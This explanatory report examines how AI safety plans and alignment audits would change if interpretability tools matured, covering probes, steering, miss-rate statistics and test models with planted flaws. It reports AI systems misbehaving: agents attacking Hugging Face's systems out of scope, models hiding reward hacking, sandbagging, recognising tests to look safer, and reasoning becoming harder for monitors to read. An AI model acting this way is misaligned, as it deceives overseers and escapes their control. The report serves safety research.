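# How safety plans would change if interpretability matured before transformative AI

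## Why current safety plans assume that models cannot be read

Interpretability is the study of what a trained AI model computes, based on its weights and internal activity rather than its answers. Researchers can already find individual concepts and short chains of reasoning inside large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. But they cannot yet inspect one of the most capable models and certify what it is trying to achieve. Most safety plans for transformative AI (AI capable enough to change the economy and the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution) therefore assume that nobody will know a model's aims when it matters, and they rely on safeguards that should work even if those aims are bad. If interpretability matured before such AI arrived, that assumption would no longer hold, and planners would have to reconsider what each safeguard is for.

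### Why a trained network is opaque

An ordinary program follows instructions written by a programmer, so a food-delivery app offers a tip button because someone wrote the instructions for one. A language model contains no such instructions. It is a neural network, made of many simple units, loosely called neurons, and the connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, the Northeastern University computer scientist describes how training sets them. Training strengthens the connections when the network gets an answer right, weakens them when it gets one wrong, and repeats this billions of times. This procedure keeps whatever works, and nobody specifies the method by which the network reaches its answers.

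Researchers often say that models are grown, not built. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares developers to gardeners in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Developers choose the network's architecture, data and learning algorithm, as a gardener chooses a species and puts up a trellis, but the exact structure that grows is unpredictable and hard to explain. Amodei's colleague Josh Batson uses the same image in Jeffrey's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, as does Alex Mallen of the safety organisation Redwood Research in VandeHei and Allen's *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

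The developer of a model can look up every weight and record every neuron's activity while the model works, but can't translate this data into an explanation of what the model is doing. Bau points out that a neuroscientist may need five years to observe a handful of neurons in a mouse, whereas a computer scientist can collect billions of signals from an artificial network in minutes. Bau reduces the problem to two questions: what information does the network hold, and which of it does the network use to reach a decision? The distinction matters for safety because any model trained on novels and newspapers will hold some representation of lying, and finding that representation doesn't show that the model lies.

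### Hidden goals, and why good behaviour does not rule them out

Suppose a company trains a model to write software and rewards it whenever the code passes a set of automatic checks. The model might come to aim at writing working code, or it might equally come to aim at passing the checks. Both versions earn the same reward and look the same to an observer until the checks contain a loophole. The version that aims at passing the checks will then exploit the loophole instead of fixing the bug. A hidden goal is an aim like this that a model's behavior in training and testing does not reveal. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject.

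More worryingly, a capable model with the wrong aims could work out that developers retrain or discard models that misbehave, and so behave well while it expects someone to be checking. Amodei thinks training could produce both an ability to deceive and an inclination to seek power without anyone intending either. In 2025 he conceded that the case was mostly theoretical, since nobody had caught a model deceiving people or seeking power outside rather artificial experiments. He sympathised both with people who found the argument compelling and with people who found it laughable.

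A behavioural test looks only at a model's inputs and outputs, and testers can try only a sample of the situations the model will meet. The trait they are looking for, such as deceptiveness, would also distort the result. Amodei compares the method to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is clearly unreliable.

There is some evidence for the second difficulty. A model shows what researchers call evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. The Astral Codex Ten essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how Anthropic became suspicious of Claude Mythos's good results and built a detector for the internal signature of "this is a test". The signature was present in 8 to 17% of cases. When the researchers suppressed it, the model became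 modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions and misuse, while deception and power-seeking hardly changed. These results are only partly reassuring, because nobody knows how much of the awareness the suppression removed, and the altered figures may still make the model look safer than it is. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, opens his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with the same problem in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

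Misalignment is no longer hypothetical. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. VandeHei and Allen quote the written reasoning of one agent, which acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because the task seemed impossible and the other agents were doing it too. That agent put its reasons in writing where investigators could find them, so its goal wasn't hidden. Safety planners worry about agents that act the same way without writing down their reasons. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that alignment auditing, the structured investigation of whether a particular model is misaligned, was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, with interpretability as his example.

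### What it means to read a model

Amodei's essay describes a language model that answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the model worked this out or had memorised the pairing. Anthropic's researchers traced the activity inside the model and found intermediate steps involving Texas, although that word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The representation of Dallas activates a representation of Texas through a group of connections that handles the relation "located within". Texas and "capital" then together activate "Austin". Researchers call such a chain a circuit.

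Single neurons seldom stand for anything so tidy, which is why the work took years. Most of those that researchers examined responded to a jumble of unrelated things, and the usual explanation is that a network has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. Three terms recur in the attempts to untangle this:

- A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to one concept, such as Texas, or hesitation.
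- A probe is a simple detector that compares a model's current activity with the pattern researchers have recorded for one concept, and reports how closely the two agree.
- Steering means turning a feature up or down by hand while the model runs, and watching how its behaviour changes.

In a toy model with three neurons, if the average activity while the model processes text about cats is (0.8, 0, 0.35), those numbers define a direction in three-dimensional space. A probe measures how closely later activity points in that direction. Activity of (0.4, 0, 0.175) points in exactly the same direction at half the strength. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so one state can point partly towards many concepts at once. The best-known example of steering is Golden Gate Claude, a version of an Anthropic model in which researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model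 brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Steering also lets researchers check whether a reading is right. When a model is asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the concept France becomes active before the model answers "euro". According to the essay *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, when Anthropic's researchers replaced France with China at that point, the model gave China's currency instead. So the model was using the concept, which answers Bau's second question in at least this case.

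All of this is far from the internals reading that a safety plan needs, meaning a claim about a model's goals, beliefs or plans that is based on its internals and not on what it says or does. A goal may be harder to find than a fact like "Texas", because it may have no single location and no word that fits it. The list of features found so far is also far from complete. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

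### The hedges

Since nobody can verify what a model is aiming at, developers and governments fall back on safeguards that do without that knowledge. A safeguard kept for this reason is a hedge. The main ones are these:

- Restricting and monitoring AI agents: limit what an agent can reach, and watch what it does, so that a misaligned one gets few chances to do damage.
- Reading the chain of thought: check the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts.
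- Arguing that a model is too weak to do harm: show by testing that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Non-agentic designs: build systems that predict or answer questions, and don't let them act in the world.
- Slowing development: buy time for safety work before the next, more capable model.

Reading the chain of thought is a behavioural method rather than a form of interpretability, because the model produces that text and may leave things out. Models seem to be leaving out more over time. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had reported its GPT-6 Astra to be harder to monitor in this respect than GPT-5.6 Sol. The argument from weakness is even more clearly temporary, because it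 fails once a model is strong enough.

### The race

Whether planners will still need the hedges when transformative AI arrives depends on whether interpretability matures first. In 2025, Amodei described the two as being in a race. He wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability producing an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. This scan could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick a model past its restrictions. But he also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, three to nine years before the scan. Anthropic's more modest goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but such AI could already have arrived by then.

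Amodei did not treat the race as all or nothing, since each advance lets researchers diagnose somewhat more. He also proposed three ways to help interpretability win. More researchers could move into the field. Governments could require companies to disclose how they use interpretability before a release. Export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, and they might use part of it to get the scan working before going further. The last proposal assumes that the leaders would pause, and Amodei admitted in a footnote that he was quite sceptical of that, given how much money is at stake.

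AI development has sped up since then. Amodei himself came round to asking for a slowdown in September 2026. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports his two reasons: AI systems were now helping to build their successors across the industry, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents could do. His company, Anthropic, has not obviously slowed. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. The newsletter *AI #193* quotes Anthropic's filing for a share sale, in which the company warns investors that it may "imminently" meet its internal definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

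Progress in interpretability is harder to judge. Lindsey says Anthropic's team has shifted substantially from the long-term project of fully understanding networks towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is not necessarily a retreat from the 2027 goal, which was to detect problems. Detection may not require full understanding, and the team is now working on it more directly than before. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire claimed in October 2026 that most neurons make sense once researchers stop expecting them to match human categories. If he is right, tools for detecting problems could arrive much sooner than planners have assumed.

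### What people hope for

Chris Olah, who did more than anyone to found the field and later co-founded Anthropic, was optimistic long before these results. In 2019 another safety researcher published a summary of his views, which Olah called pretty accurate. He believed that with enough effort people could turn a network into something like readable computer code, perhaps as long as the code of a whole operating system but faithful to the original. The main benefit would be that developers could inspect a model before release and, if it had learned the wrong thing, discard it and train another. He also hoped that engineers would design models deliberately instead of by trial and error, that they could give a model feedback on its method as well as its answer, and that some models might serve as "microscopes", which people would study to learn what they knew but never allow to act.

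The second chance works only if the model isn't actively deceiving the tools. Olah also guessed that models would get easier to read as they approached human ability, because their concepts would become crisper, and then harder to read as they surpassed it, because their concepts would become alien. If so, interpretability might work well for the first transformative systems and fail for their successors.

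Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy and works at OpenAI, made the most sweeping recent statement of this hope in October 2026, in response to Cammarata. He wrote that if interpretability were solved, developers could turn down the parts of a model responsible for cheating and deceiving, explain any strange behaviour precisely, and scan models for deception while they are in use. In his view, this would solve many of the hardest problems of AI safety or bring them far closer to being solved. Ball added that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about neurons and wrong about what follows. His employer also has an interest in the matter, since it had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Specialists were less enthusiastic. One observer quoted in *I Can See Everything*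 said the excitement came largely from OpenAI staff outside the field, while interpretability researchers called the work fine. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda worries that understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless may contribute to something quite different when it fires together with others.

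Someone drafting a safety plan might hope to use interpretability in four ways. The first is an alignment audit, which ends in a decision about whether to use the model. Anthropic has rehearsed this by having one team plant a flaw in a model and asking other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The second is correction. Amodei imagines developers examining a model, treating the problem and examining it again, as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. A bolder version, called retargeting, would edit the model's internals directly to change its goals.

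The third use is treaty verification. Governments that agree to limits on AI would need a way to check each other's models. A state could train a model to behave well in front of foreign inspectors, but faking the model's internals might be harder.

The fourth is delegation, which means handing safety research to AI systems. Some delegation is already under way in AI development generally. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads about 26% of the company's research and development tasks under human supervision, up from practically none in February. A misaligned AI could sabotage such work in ways that its supervisors would miss, so the case for delegating more of it depends heavily on whether anyone can establish the AI's goals.

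## Deciding whether the tools are good enough to rely on

People who say that interpretability has "matured" may mean only that researchers recently used it to find a real problem in a real model, or they may mean that a scan which finds nothing is a good reason to release the model. A safety plan has to specify which of these it assumes, because evidence for the first claim does little to support the second, stronger one.

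### Five rungs of reliability

The possible claims form a ladder, and a plan can lean harder on the tools at each higher rung:

1. Finding: the tools sometimes uncover a problem.
2. Added evidence: auditors with the tools do better than auditors who have only behavioural tests.
3. Detection: the tools catch most of the problems that exist.
4. Clearance: when the tools find nothing, that supports the claim that there is nothing to find.
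5. Editing: researchers can change a model's goal precisely and leave the rest of the model as it was.

Detection is easy to confuse with clearance, but tools that catch 80% of misaligned models still pass one in five. Editing belongs on the top rung only when it is precise. Researchers could make crude edits, such as making a model obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge, long before they could detect most problems. But a developer who edits a goal must also show that the old goal is gone, which is a clearance claim.

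The four uses of interpretability need different rungs, and the rung also depends on whether the tools supplement other safeguards or replace them.

| Use | Rung at which the tools start to help | Rung needed to rely on the tools alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment audit | Added evidence | Clearance |
| Correction | Detection, to see whether the treatment worked | Clearance, and editing for retargeting |
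| Treaty verification | Detection, which may deter cheating | Clearance, against a state that is trying to fool the tools |
| Delegation of safety research | Added evidence, while people still check the work | Clearance |

Treaty verification is the hardest use of interpretability tools at any given level of maturity. A company that audits its own model wants to know whether it is misaligned, whereas a state that breaks a treaty has a strong incentive to train its model against the inspectors' tools. Inspectors would therefore learn little from a miss rate (the share of misaligned models that an audit passes as clean) measured by a company on its own models.

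### Testing a claimed rung

One confirmed case is enough to rely on a tool for finding features, but researchers have to confirm it by intervening on the model. They suppress or replace the suspected feature and check that the behaviour changes, as they did when they replaced a model's internal representation of France with that of China. They should also run the tool on a network with random weights. If the explanations are equally tidy there, their tidiness is not evidence that the tool has found anything the model learned.

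Relying more heavily on the tools also requires more complete explanations. The University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* (2026) lists five standards for judging an explanation of a model: how accurately it identifies the processes behind a behaviour, how completely it explains the behaviour, whether the findings stay consistent, whether tests can verify them, and how easily people can understand them. An accurate explanation of one small part of the network can reveal a problem, but to rule out problems, researchers also need to know what the rest of the network does.

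A test of added evidence compares two groups of auditors on the same models. Both groups can question the model and read its chain of thought, but only one has the interpretability tools. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, ran such a comparison with an AI auditor and 163 language models with planted medical biases. All three of their tools helped the auditor find a racial bias, but one of them, which steers the model towards honesty, made the auditor worse at finding an age bias. Without any tools, the auditor's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias in its own reasoning. A fair test of this rung should therefore include plenty of models that do not mention their flaws, since developers would need the tools for those models.

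To test edits, researchers can borrow a design from neuropsychology called double dissociation. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) applies it to abstract patterns such as the tipping point. The researchers asked a model to name both the pattern and the topic of a text. When they silenced the neurons associated with the pattern, the model named a wrong pattern but still got the topic right. When they silenced the topic's neurons, it no longer named the topic correctly but still got the pattern right. Silencing at least as many random neurons changed neither answer. A convincing test of retargeting would similarly show that the edit changes the model's goal while preserving its other abilities, and that a random edit of the same size has no such effect. The edit would also have to work in situations that researchers hadn't used to develop it.

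### What a perfect score is worth

Claims about detection and clearance depend on the miss rate, which a developer can estimate only by giving auditors models whose flaws are known. Suppose a company trains 60 test models with planted flaws, mixes them with clean models and gives them all to auditors who don't know which are which. If the auditors catch all 60, the observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher.

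If auditors miss a share *m* of flawed models in the long run, they catch any one of them with probability 1 − *m*, and all *n* of them with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of *m* that would make a perfect score less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is the solution of (1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. If the auditors catch the flaws in all 60 test models, the company can say with 95% confidence that they miss at most 5% of flawed models. To claim a miss rate of at most 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 test models and no misses. One miss in 60 raises the bound from 5% to about 8%, and with one miss the 0.1% claim would require about 4,700 models.

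The formula also assumes that each test model is an independent draw from the population the company cares about. Wang and colleagues' 163 models contained only three biases, concerning patients' gender, age and race. Had the auditor caught the bias in every model, the formula would have supported a miss rate below 1.8% for those three biases. But repeating a flaw across many models adds little evidence about whether the auditor would catch other kinds. For flaws in general, the sample contains only three items, and catching all three leaves an upper bound of 63% on the miss rate. The auditors must also not have tuned their tools on the test models, or they will score well without being any better at finding new flaws.

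### What a clean result leaves

When a scan of a model finds nothing, the developer wants to know how likely the model is to be misaligned anyway. The miss rate alone is not enough to work this out, because the answer also depends on how likely misalignment was before the scan (the prior) and how often the tools raise false alarms.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are misaligned, a prior of 10%. The tools detect 95% of misaligned models, the rate that 60 catches out of 60 would support, and raise a false alarm on 5% of good ones. They then pass 5 misaligned models and 855 good ones, so 0.58% of the 860 models that pass are misaligned. They flag 95 misaligned models and 45 good ones, so 68% of the 140 flagged models are misaligned.

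If the tools detect only 60% of misaligned models, 40 misaligned models pass instead of 5. A model that passes then has a 4.5% chance (40 in 895) of being misaligned, nearly eight times as high as before. The scan reduces the risk by a little more than half compared with not scanning.

| Risk before the scan | Risk after a clean result, 95% detection | Risk after a clean result, 60% detection | Chance that an alarm is right, 95% detection |
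|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.42% | 16% |
| 10% | 0.58% | 4.5% | 68% |
| 50% | 5% | 30% | 95% |

Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics comes from the prior in the first column. Someone who starts at 1% was probably willing to release the model anyway, and would expect five out of six alarms to be false. At 50%, a clean result from good tools still leaves a one in twenty risk. Better tools narrow this disagreement but don't remove it, because interpreting a scan still requires a prior from elsewhere.

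A developer can also work backwards from an acceptable risk. With a 10% prior and a 5% false alarm rate, the miss rate must be about 0.86% to bring the risk after a clean result down to 0.1%. Showing this would require about 350 test models with no misses. That is far fewer than 3,000, but the lower number depends entirely on the prior being right.

A developer might arrive at the 10% prior after the model has passed a set of behavioural tests. The relevant detection rate is then the tools' rate on misaligned models that pass those tests. It may be much lower than their rate on misaligned models in general, because the behavioural tests have already filtered out the ones that are easiest to detect. If the tools miss the same misaligned models as the behavioural tests, a clean result from the tools adds almost no evidence that the model is aligned.

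### Planted flaws and natural flaws

All these calculations use a detection rate measured on test models. Researchers usually make a test model by training an ordinary model further on a narrow set of examples until it shows the chosen flaw. A model that became misaligned by accident would acquire its flaw during long, varied training, mixed in with everything else it learned. The planted flaw is probably easier to find, for several reasons.

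The best-documented reason is that narrow training leaves traces. Minder and colleagues, whose 2026 work Wang and colleagues build on, compared the internal activity of test models with that of the models they came from. The difference often revealed the subject of the extra training. In their version, Wang and colleagues run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, average the difference over the first five word fragments of each passage, and translate the result into words. An AI judge then counts how many of the words relate to the planted flaw. The passages are unrelated to the flaw, so any related words come from the way researchers built the test model. In one published set, models that had learned a false fact about baking cakes from synthetic documents scored only 75 to 78%, where 100% would mean no visible trace.

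This check also requires a clean original to compare against. A developer who worries that the main training introduced a flaw may have earlier versions of the model, but cannot be sure that any of them is clean.

Tests with planted flaws are also limited because researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and auditors from the same field will probably think of similar ones. The most important natural flaw may be one that neither group would think of.

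But test models can also be unrealistic in ways that make flaws harder to find. Narrow training often damages a model's general abilities. Wang and colleagues examined 80 released models that researchers had trained to follow a secret rule, for example about which cars to buy. These models kept only 86% of the original model's score for conversation and 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. They had been trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce a given answer. Wang and colleagues rebuilt them using direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The rebuilt models were much closer to normal. Where general ability improved most, the rule also became easier to recover with one interpretability tool, the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into the words it is closest to producing.

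The same pattern appeared across 19 models from another released set, where the logit lens did better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). It did not hold among the medical models with a gender bias, where a similar tool recovered less information about the bias from models that had kept more of their conversational ability. So an unrealistic test model can bias the estimated miss rate in either direction, and lowering the score by a few points would not correct for this. Wang and colleagues also note that their evidence is correlational.

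Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone building such models use preference training and average the finished model's weights with those of the original. In one case, as they kept less of the change in weights, the model's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning moved back towards the original's. The planted bias stayed about as frequent when they kept 80% of the change, but became too weak to count at 60% or less. They disagree with Minder and colleagues' recommendation to hide the traces by mixing ordinary conversations into the training data. In all six of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, mixing made the model's written reasoning less natural. One conversation dataset, for example, raised the share of reasoning written as bullet points from 1.5% to 11.1%. All 11 earlier projects that Wang and colleagues reviewed measured whether the planted behaviour appeared, and eight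 reported at least something more, such as general knowledge, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold a normal conversation.

A plan could also include testing the tools on flaws that arose by accident in earlier models and that developers discovered later. Auditors who don't know the history would try to find the flaw in the old model. These cases are more realistic than planted ones, but they are a biased sample too, because developers discovered most of them through the model's behaviour. The sample will contain few flaws that behaviour doesn't reveal, which are the ones interpretability is supposed to catch. The 60% in the calculation above is therefore an illustration, and nobody yet has a good estimate of the real figure.

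### Whether most neurons can be read

Clearance depends on how much of a model researchers can explain. The most optimistic recent evidence on this comes from Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. Researchers usually explain confusing neurons by superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons for lack of space. Cammarata helped develop this view, but in the essay he says he now thinks it is mostly wrong.

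Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers treated it as proof that models pack unrelated features into one neuron arbitrarily. Cammarata looked again and concluded that it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. Hindustan Times adds that it responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann or a snail. In language models, he describes neurons that branch out to related patterns as they learn. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation. Another neuron seemed to respond to an arbitrary mixture of words with "pr", encoded web addresses and Bengali text. According to the essay's quotations in *I Can See Everything*, he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them.

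In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, he counts the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activity as separate "poles". His preliminary estimate is that about 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

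Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and calls its boldest claim, that reading neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, "highly speculative". *I Can See Everything* warns against treating the jump from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement, since the model, the tools and the standard all changed. The standard matters most, because a judge who looks for one idea behind a neuron's responses, and may describe it as loosely as "a sense of righteousness about a bargain", will find a single meaning in more neurons than a judge who has to predict when each neuron fires.

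Neel Nanda raised two objections to the claim that neurons are already "clean", with one meaning each. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought that several of the supposedly clean neurons still had multiple meanings. His other objection was that even if every neuron were clean, neurons could combine to represent something else. For example, a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks could together represent a plan to take over the world, and a list of what each neuron means would not reveal that plan. Even counting only pairs, a model with 1.1 million neurons has about 600 billion possible combinations.

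Later studies have tested some of these claims, with mixed results. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) supports Cammarata. It examines transcoders, which learn a set of artificial features to stand in for a layer of the network. Many of these features were close copies of single neurons, whose activity predicted almost perfectly where the features would fire. So some of the tools built to avoid the difficulty of interpreting neurons may have been reproducing those neurons. An outside group also read neurons directly for *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which presents a Tamil-first model, taking 120 neurons from each of several language models. The paper warns that the AI agents that labelled the neurons read English better than Tamil, which may have inflated the number they found unclear in the Tamil model. This fits Cammarata's argument that confusion about a neuron can be the observer's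 fault, and shows how much the percentages depend on who does the labelling.

Goodfire has also studied groups of neurons instead of single ones. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons that repeatedly work together. They recorded which neurons most influenced the next word on 10 million pieces of text, linked those that kept appearing together, and used an algorithm to sort them into groups of up to 128. They then tested each group on new text. A group passed if removing it substantially changed the model's prediction, and if keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers left the prediction largely intact.

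A group of six neurons makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Those six do the work of more than 86,000 neurons in their layers. Removing any one has almost no effect because the others compensate, but removing several disrupts the prediction. A researcher who tested these neurons one at a time would conclude that none mattered, so Nanda's concern about combinations applies even to harmless behavior such as following English grammar.

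Across all the new text, such groups explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled groups. They explained the contributions of at least 12 layers for 3.3% of prompts. Common phrases accounted for 42% of the groups that the researchers classified, and retrieval and computation for less than 4%. Shilov and colleagues note that their method covers only the last position in a text, that 10.3% is not an upper limit, and that failing to find a group does not establish that none exists. The method can't yet rule out a missed group even for simple rules, and a goal would presumably be harder to find than the rule for "an".

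More abstract ideas may involve far more neurons. In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, each pattern occupied 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model, and the vast majority of these also served other patterns or topics. If "deceive the auditors" resembles "tipping point" more than it resembles the rule for "an", clean single neurons will help less than expected from the headline figures. The rule for "an" needs only six neurons, while Cammarata's unexplained 2 to 4% would be 22,000 to 44,000 neurons if it held in a model of 1.1 million.

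Superposition therefore remains an open question. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still gives it as a reason why neurons respond to unrelated things. The survey also points out that a network may have coherent concepts that people have no words for, and that most research has focused on concepts people readily understand. Chris Olah has similarly worried that a large part of a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter", as Dean Ball recalls in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

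### The case against clearance

Nanda made a broader argument in 2025, in reply to Amodei's essay on the urgency of interpretability. He explained why he no longer believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He still accepts the usual argument for that belief, which is that a deceptive model could fake its answers more easily than its internals. But he objects that people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a strict standard and forget to apply it to interpretability.

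Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Current tools make many errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. A more fundamental problem is that researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis about a model, but failing to find a mechanism for deception doesn't prove that there is none. Nanda asks whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure. He also thinks it is implausible from the start that anyone could be highly confident about any complex property of a complex system across situations that nobody can predict. Even the statistical part of a 99.9% claim would take about 3,000 perfectly representative test models, by the earlier calculation.

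One reader replied that researchers who understand 99.9% of a model don't have to prove anything about the rest, because they can build and run a version that contains only the part they understand. This would remove any mechanism for deception in the other 0.1%, and the remaining version might still be capable enough to do safety research or supervise other models. Clearing a model for use would then be an engineering problem instead of a search for hidden mechanisms.

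Other participants accepted the principle but doubted that anyone could carry it out. One said that no explanation so far had accounted for more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered. Another objected that a reconstruction can include things researchers don't understand, for instance in the exact strength of each feature, and that a 99.9% understanding would be a very long list of small rules whose combined effect nobody could foresee. The later experiment by Shilov and colleagues shows that researchers are still far from meeting this standard. Their test of keeping only the neurons in a group is a small version of the same idea, and it works for one or more layers on about a tenth of prompts, with the rest of the model still running.

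Another reply is that experiments on test models may understate the advantage of interpretability over behavioural methods, such as asking a model about its hidden goals. Behavioural methods have worked surprisingly well on test models, but researchers haven't put much effort into making those models *sound* good, whereas companies train their products heavily to come across as friendly and helpful. A commercial model's answers may therefore be much less trustworthy than a test model's, while the training may have affected its internals less. Nanda agreed in principle, and said that he had tried to suggest behavioural methods that would still work after such training. The reply holds only if developers don't also train against the internals, which a later section discusses.

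Nanda's argument still supports reaching the detection rung and using what is available there. He thinks that interpretability can provide evidence whose errors differ from those of behavioural tests, and that imperfect safeguards are well worth having for the first transformative systems, which should be much easier to evaluate than a superintelligence. Superposition, one of the obstacles he listed, would also matter less if Cammarata turned out to be right, though the long list of small rules would remain.

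He also leaves open the possibility that AIs could make the tools good enough to clear a model. He says he can't predict what would happen if a very large number of highly capable AIs worked on interpretability, which he thinks could well happen before superintelligence. They might inspect every feature of a model individually, which no human team could do. Anyone planning on this would have to trust those AIs before there were tools good enough to clear them, or find a way to check their results without trusting them.

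## Running alignment audits as a routine

AI companies already do large parts of an alignment audit before a major release and publish the results in a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. Most of the evidence is still behavioural. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the two sections devoted to the model's internals take up 11 of the alignment assessment's 68 pages, though some of the case studies also use interpretability tools. Mature interpretability would leave the general procedure much the same, but the conclusions would depend more on internal evidence.

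### The order of an audit

A full audit has seven steps:

1. Fix the questions: write down which problems to look for, and which result would block a release, before seeing any results.
2. Secure access to the model's weights, its training data and the versions saved during training, called checkpoints.
3. Read the internals for candidate problems, such as a feature for deception that is active while the model reports on its own work.
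4. Test each candidate by intervening on it: suppress or strengthen the feature, and see whether behaviour changes more than it does after a meaningless edit of the same size.
5. Confirm the problem in behaviour, by finding a situation in which the unedited model acts on it.
6. Decide whether to release, restrict, retrain or abandon the model.
7. Record what the auditors found, what they could not check and who made the decision.

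Auditors need to choose their questions before they look at a model's features, because a large model has millions of them and anyone browsing will find some that look odd. When Anthropic compared checkpoints of Opus 4.6, it found that a feature for spiritual and metaphysical content had become significantly more active across many kinds of test. It is hard to say whether a change like that matters without a question chosen beforehand. The blogger thezvi makes a related complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about Anthropic's tests for biological and cyber risk. Scores rise with each model, and readers never learn which score would have triggered stricter safeguards.

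A case from the Opus 4.6 assessment shows why auditors need the training data as well as the weights. While solving a geometry problem during training, the model repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but wrote 48. It apologised, blamed a demon and finally answered 48. The training records showed that the answer key was wrong and that the model had been rewarded for saying 48. Someone who could only chat with the model would probably have seen its behaviour as confusion. The model had memorised the wrong answer and gave it despite its own correct reasoning. Anthropic's researchers traced the answer back through the network to a feature for saying "48", which was already active while the model was reading the question. They also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, and it described a familiar problem whose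 standard answer is 48.

### Games with planted goals

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a practice audit as a game. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers, and then to conceal that objective. Four teams with different levels of access investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective. Four results are too few to show how much the access mattered, and the game can't be repeated with the same teams once they know the answer.

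Also in 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran games about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Behavioural tests alone were not enough to identify the sandbagging models. This is unsurprising, because a model that cannot do a task and one that pretends it cannot may give the same wrong answer. The result is a serious problem for any plan that relies on a model being too weak to do harm, because the evidence of weakness depends on the model trying its best in the tests.

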